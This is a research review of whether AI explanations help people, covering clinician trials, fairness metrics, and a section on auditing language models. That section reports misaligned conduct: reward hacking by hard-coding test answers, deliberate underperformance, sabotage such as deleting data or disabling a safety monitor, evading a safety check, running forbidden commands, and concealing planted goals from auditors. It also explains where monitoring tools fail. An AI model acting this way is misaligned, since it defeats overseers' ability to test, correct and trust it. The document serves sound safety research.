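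Newer experiments offer tentative support for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from working with an AI when it gave explanations. But this gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes the benefit of the AI's advice, and the systems that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

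### Trials with clinicians

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of explanations as a safeguard. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

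Each clinician was asked to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see image-based explanations of the models' predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much this changed, in percentage points:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
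|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but the result was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

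Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of an X-ray might mean that the model has found signs of disease or is relying on something irrelevant. To tell the difference, a clinician needs to know how to read an X-ray and how such models go wrong.

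The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another trial in which specialists gained little from explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so a small gain could have come from practice or from another look at the same scan.

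*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result. Clinicians made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice came with an explanation. However, the study used only cases in which the advice was correct, so clinicians had no mistakes to catch, and anything that made them trust the AI more would have raised their accuracy. The result shows that explanations can reduce under-reliance on correct advice, but a hospital couldn't use it as evidence that explanations protect patients from a faulty model.

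Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Whether more trust is good depends on how often the model is right and on what happens when it is wrong.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the model's answer. In their account, explanations often disappoint because most describe how the model reached its answer, which isn't the same as helping people verify it. A judge who can read Rudin's three rules but doesn't know whether to rely on them faces this problem.

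Their example of a useful explanation is an AI highlighting a path through a maze to support its answer that the maze can be solved. A person can trace the path to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze or trust the answer unchecked. Finding a path may take much longer than checking one, so the person saves effort on the AI's correct answers and can concentrate on the mazes it got wrong. The check is less conclusive when the highlighted path hits a wall, since the maze may still have another way through.

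Fok and Weld compared this account with 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They count written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts as verifiable in one study, where the explanations were interactive, but not in another. Their standard for success is high. The explanations in the experiment on meals made people more accurate, but count as a failure because the AI alone did slightly better.

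The account does fit the medical trials. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia. The account also helps explain why people who saw similar meals did better than people who saw a list of ingredients when the AI was wrong about a meal. The similar meals gave them something to compare with the meal in front of them.

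It also suggests combining two approaches to over-reliance that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes. One encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other uses explanations or confidence levels to help them understand how reliable the AI is. If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation should work best when it directs people to evidence about the answer.

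### Language models that cite their sources

Language models can write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Doctors could check an explanation more easily if it included sources. Fok and Weld give a passage from a trusted source as a rare example of extracted text that lets people verify an answer.

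Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then has a language model write an answer with citations. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

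Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only in cases where it could change the outcome. If the physician was wrong and CORA was right, they counted how often the physician switched. If the physician was right and CORA was wrong, they counted how often the physician kept the original answer:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
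| Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians seem to have used the sources as the verification account predicts, and this usually helped them. CORA correctly answered about 93% of the questions where most physicians thought a source supported its answer, and about 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

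Being able to check an answer quickly helps people catch mistakes only if the check comes out differently for right and wrong answers. A wrong path through a maze visibly crosses a wall, but a passage from a real textbook can seem to support a wrong diagnosis. The explanation can then make the mistake harder to catch, because the doctor believes they have already checked.

The experiment doesn't show how much difference the citations made, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the sources supported each answer, and may have been more likely to see support for answers they already found convincing. The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The published counts also imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. As in the pneumonia example,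 physicians could improve on unaided work and still often trust wrong answers and distrust right ones.

### Learning when to trust a model

People might also learn from experience to recognise the explanations a model gives when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such learning in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. They found that a typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Participants could therefore have repeated the same mistake throughout without finding out.

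In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 lower than the better of the two alone. With both, they scored 0.30 higher. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

The result is promising but uncertain. Only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the range of plausible values for their average includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have had easier tasks or more suitable explanations. Berger and colleagues also note that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable, as it often is in medicine. For example, a radiologist may never learn whether a patient had the disease.

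### Participants who were not told the rules

Some critics doubt that these experiments can show much about how people use advice. Hullman objects that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Hullman, Kale and Hartline's paper on decision experiments found that most studies claiming to show bias didn't give participants enough information, and a later version, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), repeats the finding.

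Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of disease, and recommends treating none of them. A doctor who considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat them all. If an unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm, following the model would miss 30 cases and cause 120 units, while treating everyone would mean 70 unnecessary treatments and 70 units. But a researcher who counts only correct diagnoses would score the doctor 30 out of 100 and record 70 cases of under-reliance, because that score treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

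Hullman and colleagues also point out that a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance. A doctor who follows advice that is usually right will sometimes follow wrong advice, and although this may be recorded as over-reliance, it isn't proof of poor judgement. To decide sensibly, the doctor needs to know how often the model is right, how common the disease is and how the researcher will score each kind of mistake.

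The criticism is most damaging to claims that a bias makes people trust AI too much or too little. It is less damaging to a randomised comparison of explained advice with advice alone, because both groups get the same instructions. If both groups are equally accurate, the explanations didn't improve accuracy under those instructions. Unclear scoring also doesn't easily account for the results of Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians did better with the standard model and much worse with the biased one.

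Hullman goes further and argues that researchers can't learn anything by giving people one decision problem and evaluating them on another. That seems too strong for experiments that measure only a difference in accuracy, though they could easily miss a benefit. If some participants try to avoid missed cases and others try to avoid false alarms, their scores will vary for reasons unrelated to the explanation, and a small effect will be harder to detect. Explanations might also help people pursue a goal that the researcher didn't measure. These problems make the null results weaker evidence that explanations can't help, but they aren't evidence that explanations do help. They affect positive results too, since decisions may become more accurate but worse for the patient.

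Researchers could test how much instructions matter by telling only half of the participants how they will be scored, how accurate the model is and how common the disease is. Within each half, some people would get explanations with the model's advice and others would get the advice alone. If explanations helped only the people who had been given this information, that would suggest that many of the earlier null results were due more to the instructions than to the explanations. Participants who see the correct answer after each case may gradually learn some of this information anyway, including what counts as success and how often the model achieves it.

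## Safety: whether explanations help auditors find hidden faults in language models

The clinicians in these experiments judged one answer at a time. A company about to release a language model wants to check its behaviour more broadly for faults that nobody has noticed, such as flattering every user or favouring one country in political advice. An *auditor* is a person or AI system that looks for such faults. Auditors mostly work by talking to the model, but a fault may appear only in rare situations, and asking the model about it may produce a false denial.

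White-box tools have helped auditors find hidden faults less than one might expect. They should be most useful for this task, because an auditor can't work out a model's activations from its words.

### How an auditing game works

If an auditor examines a real model and finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. In an auditing game, researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. They train a model to behave badly in a specific way, and usually also train it not to admit this. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then investigate the model for a limited time and report what they think is wrong with it. The researchers can then check whether the auditors found the planted fault.

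Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from the program that graded its answers during training, and three of the four human teams discovered it. This showed that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to compare tools. The teams also differed in skill, and none could play again once they knew the answer.

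Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a solution that replaces the human auditors with AI agents. An agent has no memory of earlier attempts when it starts a game, so researchers can run it many times on the same model, with and without a tool. The tool's uplift is the share of games won with the tool minus the share won without it.

In the game by Marks and colleagues, Anthropic's agent won 13% of the time alone, and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. In one game, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

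White-box tools succeeded here, but the test covered only one model, and Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results. The agents also sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so their results may not show which tools would help human auditors.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) played the game on a much larger scale. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

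The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and others on invented documents that describe a model showing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two levels of concealment, they had 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end of each game it made ten guesses, and it won if any of them described the planted behaviour. In each set-up it played 16 games against each model, for a total of 896.

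With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of its games. The three most successful tools were *black-box tools*, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts and gives the agent all the responses. The prompts require the model under investigation to continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer someone else has started, rather than answer an ordinary question.

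| Tool added to chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages to write | 53.2% |
| Many answers to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

There were five white-box set-ups: two kinds of steering vector, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they would favour. Their average effect, in percentage points compared with chat alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

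| How the behaviour was planted | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Models that were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment were the hardest to audit. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools made the results worse.

White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 games. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because dictionary entries about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so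 it may be a favourable example.

The rules made the agent's task easier, because every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a fault, and reporting nine imaginary faults along with a real one would waste a great deal of engineers' time. The benchmark may therefore overstate the usefulness of tools that produce many false leads.

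### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Running the agent hundreds of times is slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using a quicker test, which checked whether a tool's output contained useful clues about the planted behaviour. This test is a proxy, much like a faithfulness score. Some tools did well on it but didn't help the agent identify the behaviour, a discrepancy the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

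One cause was that agents often did not use their tools. When the agent had to write its own texts for the model to continue, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its games and won about as often as with chat alone. The same technique became the best in the benchmark once a second model wrote the texts. The tool gave the same access to the model as before, so the gain of about 23 points came from making it easier to use.

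Other tools distracted the agent. Some agents could read summaries of test conversations conducted by Petri, an automated auditing program. Those that read them questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents identify a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong (in 41 of 64 games, up from 17), but made them worse at identifying a model that withheld information to protect animals (in 37 games, down from 60). Steering models towards honesty was worse, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

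Agents also had trouble turning clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned a good clue, entries about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. They made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents mistook this for flattery.

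Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. If so, the poor results for white-box tools are partly due to the agent that used them. Other experiments used stronger auditors, but most of the tools didn't help them much more.

### What an auditor could learn by asking

Zhong and colleagues warn that an auditor may be able to learn what a white-box tool seems to reveal just by questioning the model, and they built their benchmark, *Pando*, around this problem. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to cases described by ten details. Each model follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of those details. In one scenario, an AI system decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might be to break it when logging is off, oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained a third of the models to give the true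 rule as their reason, a third to give a false reason based on other details, and a third to give no reason.

The auditor was GPT-5.1, a much larger model. It saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information about the same ten cases, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another language model applied this rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of decisions they predicted correctly:

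| What the auditor saw | Model trained to give no reason | Model trained to give the true reason | Model trained to give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
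| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

*Gradients* are attribution scores based on tiny changes to the inputs, and *relevance patching* refines the same idea. When the models gave no reason or a false one, these methods improved on the ten decisions alone by about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and *circuit tracing*, which follows how internal patterns influence one another, gave no reliable benefit.

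The column for true reasons shows why an experiment needs to include questioning the models. Without that comparison, relevance patching's gain of 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone would look like the best result for any white-box tool. Asking the models improved the predictions by 8.8 points.

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why gradients helped when the other tools didn't. For a sample of the models, they checked whether each tool's scores could distinguish the details in the hidden rule from the other details. Gradient methods did this fairly well, while sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. Most of the tools mainly reflected which details the model was reading, whether or not those details affected its decision. Even relevance patching helped the auditor more to identify the right details than to find the cut-offs, such as a risk of 70. As a result, much of what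 it revealed didn't improve predictions.

A simple program that didn't use the models' internals also scored close to the gradient methods. It used the fact that the rules were decision trees to search for trees that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns. Better reasoning about the same ten decisions might therefore have achieved much of the gradient methods' uplift. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage when the auditor saw only three decisions, improving predictions by about 10 points for models that gave no reason or a false one. It may be most useful when examples of the behaviour are rare or hard to collect.

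An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments, its best version of the auditor scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching, and the agent hadn't found any new kind of useful information inside the models.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour that ordinary models had picked up without anyone intending it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short program and said that the instruction randomNum(10, 2) produces numbers from 2 to 9, when it produces numbers from 2 to 11. The program's names for the two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

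An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. About half of the claims were true. The false ones were hard to dismiss because they came from edits the agent had selected as plausible causes.

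The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the probability that each claim was true. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They measured how reliably it gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests on Gemma with various settings, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, with none of the changes distinguishable from zero.

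The tools also failed to help when the researchers tried a second target model and when they replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they knew how to use these tools and had reason to want them to work.

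The tools affected the predictions, but they misled Opus about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but not whether one caused the other. An automated judge found that the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the true claims. This fits the results from *Pando*, where tools that measured influence on the answer did best. Gradient methods might have done better here too, but Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations.

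Anyone with access to a model can make an edit and see what happens, so predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself. Auditors most need tools that read a model's internals for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues chose questions they could check, and they regard failure on these as a bad sign for harder questions. They concede that some of the claims may have been impossible to predict with any tool, and that reading a model's internals may be more useful for other purposes.

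### Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

Activation-reading tools did better in earlier games with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planting a behaviour often leaves something out of place in the activations. For example, when researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can find the word by looking for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. In the Gemma example, nothing was out of place because the cause was in the prompt.

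Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much audit results depend on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They used small models and three harmless behaviours: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines when discussing military matters. They planted each behaviour in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a version might have been easier to audit only because its behaviour was more obvious.

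The versions still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. Researchers usually train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues also tried adding the examples to an earlier stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. These versions were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers made another 96 models by *distillation*, which means training a fresh model on the responses of one that already has the behaviour. Using activation oracles, an investigator who didn't know the behaviour identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

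No method of planting a behaviour consistently made it easiest to detect. The ranking of methods varied with the behaviour, the tool and which of the two model families was tested. Even replacing the training examples with newly generated ones for the same behaviour affected the results. The tools generally worked best when the investigator could compare the model with a version that lacked the behaviour, which an auditor of a new commercial model often doesn't have.

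Black-box tools can also benefit when faults are planted in an unrealistic way. The best tool in AuditBench prompted models to continue pieces of text, which is similar to how half of them had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in about 85% of games with those models, but the published figures imply a rate of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. Its lead over the white-box tools might be much smaller for faults that arise in other ways.

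Success with planted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool will find real faults, especially if the researchers planted them in only one way. A failure may be more informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which perform poorly in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. But how much a failure reveals depends on the tool and the task. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder may have an entry for manipulation but none for a rule that combines logging with a risk above 70. Such a tool could fail to recover the rule and still detect a model's attempts to manipulate someone.

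Planted faults are still hard to replace because researchers can't score an audit without knowing the answer. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks plant each behaviour in several ways, include distilled models, and report how often each version shows the behaviour. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues are an alternative, since they use natural behaviour and still have answers researchers can check. But they cover only causes someone can remove by editing a prompt, which excludes a goal the model has in every conversation.

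### Internal tools in audits before release

AI companies already use white-box tools to examine models they intend to release. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes how it monitored activations during training. Researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found sparse autoencoder entries that corresponded to them. They regularly sampled the model's work and flagged samples in which one of these entries was unusually active. They then used Claude to sort the flagged samples and remove false alarms, such as fiction about deception, and read the most concerning ones themselves.

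In one flagged sample, an entry for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that might show how the task would be graded. In another, entries related to stealthy investigation and security bypass were active while the model found a way to run commands that its tools weren't meant to allow. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that it found this way.

These examples are good evidence that the method finds real problems, but they don't measure how much it adds over other methods. The model's actions were visible in the record of its work, so another language model might have noticed them just by reading it. A fair comparison would give both methods the same samples and count the serious problems each found for the same cost.

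Simpler white-box tools might also work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with *linear probes*, classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of the activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The probes did better and needed little compute, and disappointments like this contributed to the team's pragmatic turn. Linear probes also use a model's internals, so the result favours one white-box tool over another. Researchers using probes have to know what to look for, but Anthropic's monitoring also began mainly with a list of known concerns.

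*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders seemed promising for some exploratory tasks, such as identifying misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple alternatives achieved similar results.

Internal tools can also help explain a problem that people have already noticed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers needed the tool to think of this cause. They described the problem to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. One model listed the correct explanation among its first three in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten.

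The two models did about as well or better on three other published successes of the same tool. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have unintentionally emphasised the most relevant details. Even when a list includes the right idea, someone still has to find out which idea is correct and, in this case, locate the bad data.

Changing a model's activations can provide causal evidence that reading them can't. Anthropic did this while investigating why earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. When researchers added steering vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and did more damage. Vectors for frustration or for careful, analytical thinking had the opposite effect. The same kind of experiment showed that labels can mislead. Strongly amplifying an entry labelled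 "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse a risky task more often, not less.

Interpreting a single episode is harder. In one episode, a safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Sparse autoencoder features for secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan, but a tool that describes activations in words described the model as considering the workaround legitimate. Anthropic thinks both can be right, because the model could represent its plan as evading a check without representing this as wrong. Because the written descriptions may include invented details, Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that come up repeatedly. Nobody has an independent record of what the model was doing internally, so researchers cannot score these interpretations as they would score an auditing game.

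Anthropic has also used an auditing game to test whether its own audits would catch a dangerous model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair. They mixed these with two harmless models and ran a shorter version of the usual audit, in which Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

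The researcher identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model less than 50%. The audit used the models' behaviour, including their written reasoning, but not their activations. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this was easy to miss among thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

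Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and they say concealed sabotage needs testing next. Reading conversations may not be enough to detect it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such cases are the strongest reason to want white-box tools, but Barez and colleagues think it's unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can handle serious failures that behavioural tests miss. In AuditBench, the white-box tools did worse on average than chat alone against the models with the strongest training in concealment.

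## Fairness: whether explanations reveal or reduce discrimination

Discrimination is harder to audit than a clear fault, such as a model disabling a safety monitor, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Researchers who study explanations have measured quite different things under the name "fairness."

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. Some articles claimed that explanations show whether a model is fair, locate the source of unfairness, or help engineers remove it. Others claimed that explanations help people judge fairness for themselves, apply their own idea of fairness, or feel that a model is fair. The rest claimed only that explanations lead to fairness, without specifying what kind or for whom. Deck and colleagues found many of these claims vague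 or inconsistent with what explanation methods can do.

It helps to separate four outcomes: people feel that they or others have been treated fairly, people notice that a model is biased, people make decisions with smaller gaps between groups, and the explanations are equally good for every group. An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. A refused applicant may feel fairly treated by a bank that discriminates against her, and a loan officer may notice that a model is biased but follow its advice anyway.

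### Measuring gaps between groups

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The bank decides as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 36 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 4 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 12 |
| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 48 |

Let Ŷ be 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses, let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let A be the applicant's group. The usual measures compare one of these rates between groups, where the vertical bar means "among those with":

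approval rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | A)

rate of wrongful refusals = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A)

rate of wrongful approvals = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A)

repayment rate of approved applicants = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A)

The bank approves 62% of men and 48% of women, a gap of 14 percentage points. Its error rates are the same for both groups, as it refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and approves 20% of those who are not creditworthy. Among approved applicants, 87% of men and 75% of women repay, a gap of 12 points.

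Each measure has a matching standard of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates; *equal opportunity* requires equal rates of wrongful refusals; *equalised odds* requires equal rates of both kinds of error; and *predictive parity* requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants. The bank meets the standards of equal opportunity and equalised odds but fails the other two. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that some conflicts between these standards are unavoidable. If the groups repay at different rates, a model can't satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds while also giving accurate probabilities for each group.

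Some researchers divide one approval rate by the other instead of subtracting. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) use this ratio in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* and note that US anti-discrimination law treats a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio is 48 ÷ 62, or about 0.77.

A bank can calculate all of these numbers without an explanation, but an explanation could reveal where a gap comes from or help the people who act on a model's advice correct for its bias.

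### What a list of inputs can reveal

Many of the articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed use LIME or SHAP to check whether a model relies on a sensitive input such as gender or race, and treat low reliance as a sign of fairness. A model can pass this check and still discriminate. If it never sees an applicant's gender but marks down graduates of women's colleges, gender won't appear among the influential inputs. LIME and SHAP don't account for such correlations between inputs.

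A model can also fail the check without being unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of using standardised tests to predict success at college. Students with more money can pay for coaching and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that takes the group into account could judge poorer applicants more accurately than one that ignores it. A researcher needs a moral argument, not just a list of inputs, to show that using a sensitive input is wrong.

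In 2021, most explanation tools did little to help users detect discrimination beyond listing influential inputs. Alikhademi, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, assessed four with a checklist, including LIME and the weights of a simple linear model. All four identified influential inputs, but only one included any measure of fairness, and none let users examine how inputs they had marked as sensitive affected the model. The checklist covered only whether a feature existed, not how well it worked.

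### Noticing a biased model

People are better at spotting discrimination when the explanation mentions the sensitive input. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked more than 160 people online to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained one version on records from Broward County, Florida, which are known to be racially biased, and another on records they had adjusted to reduce that bias. Both versions predicted correctly about two thirds of the time.

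The experiment compared four styles of explanation. Two described the model as a whole, for example by listing how much weight it gave each input. The other two justified a single prediction, one by comparing the defendant with similar people and the other by listing changes that would reverse the prediction. For 23 defendants in the original records, changing only their race reversed the prediction.

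According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations of single predictions helped people see that the model had treated some defendants less fairly than others, while descriptions of the whole model made people more confident that they understood it and more inclined to think it fair. Dodge and colleagues also found that people's reactions depended on what they already thought of such models and of using race as an input.

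Goyal and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the bias comes through a stand-in for gender. They added an invented gender and university for each borrower to real records of small loans. They trained one model that used gender and another that used the university, which could be a women's college. Both models favoured men. In the first round of the experiment, 350 people each judged whether ten applicants would repay on time. The model made favourable predictions for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

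The chart made people more likely to recognise unfairness when the model used gender. It made no significant difference when the model used the university, presumably because few people associate a college's name with discrimination. A bank that relied on its loan officers to notice bias in such charts would therefore catch the direct use of gender but miss less obvious bias, which is more likely because US lenders are not allowed to use gender in these decisions.

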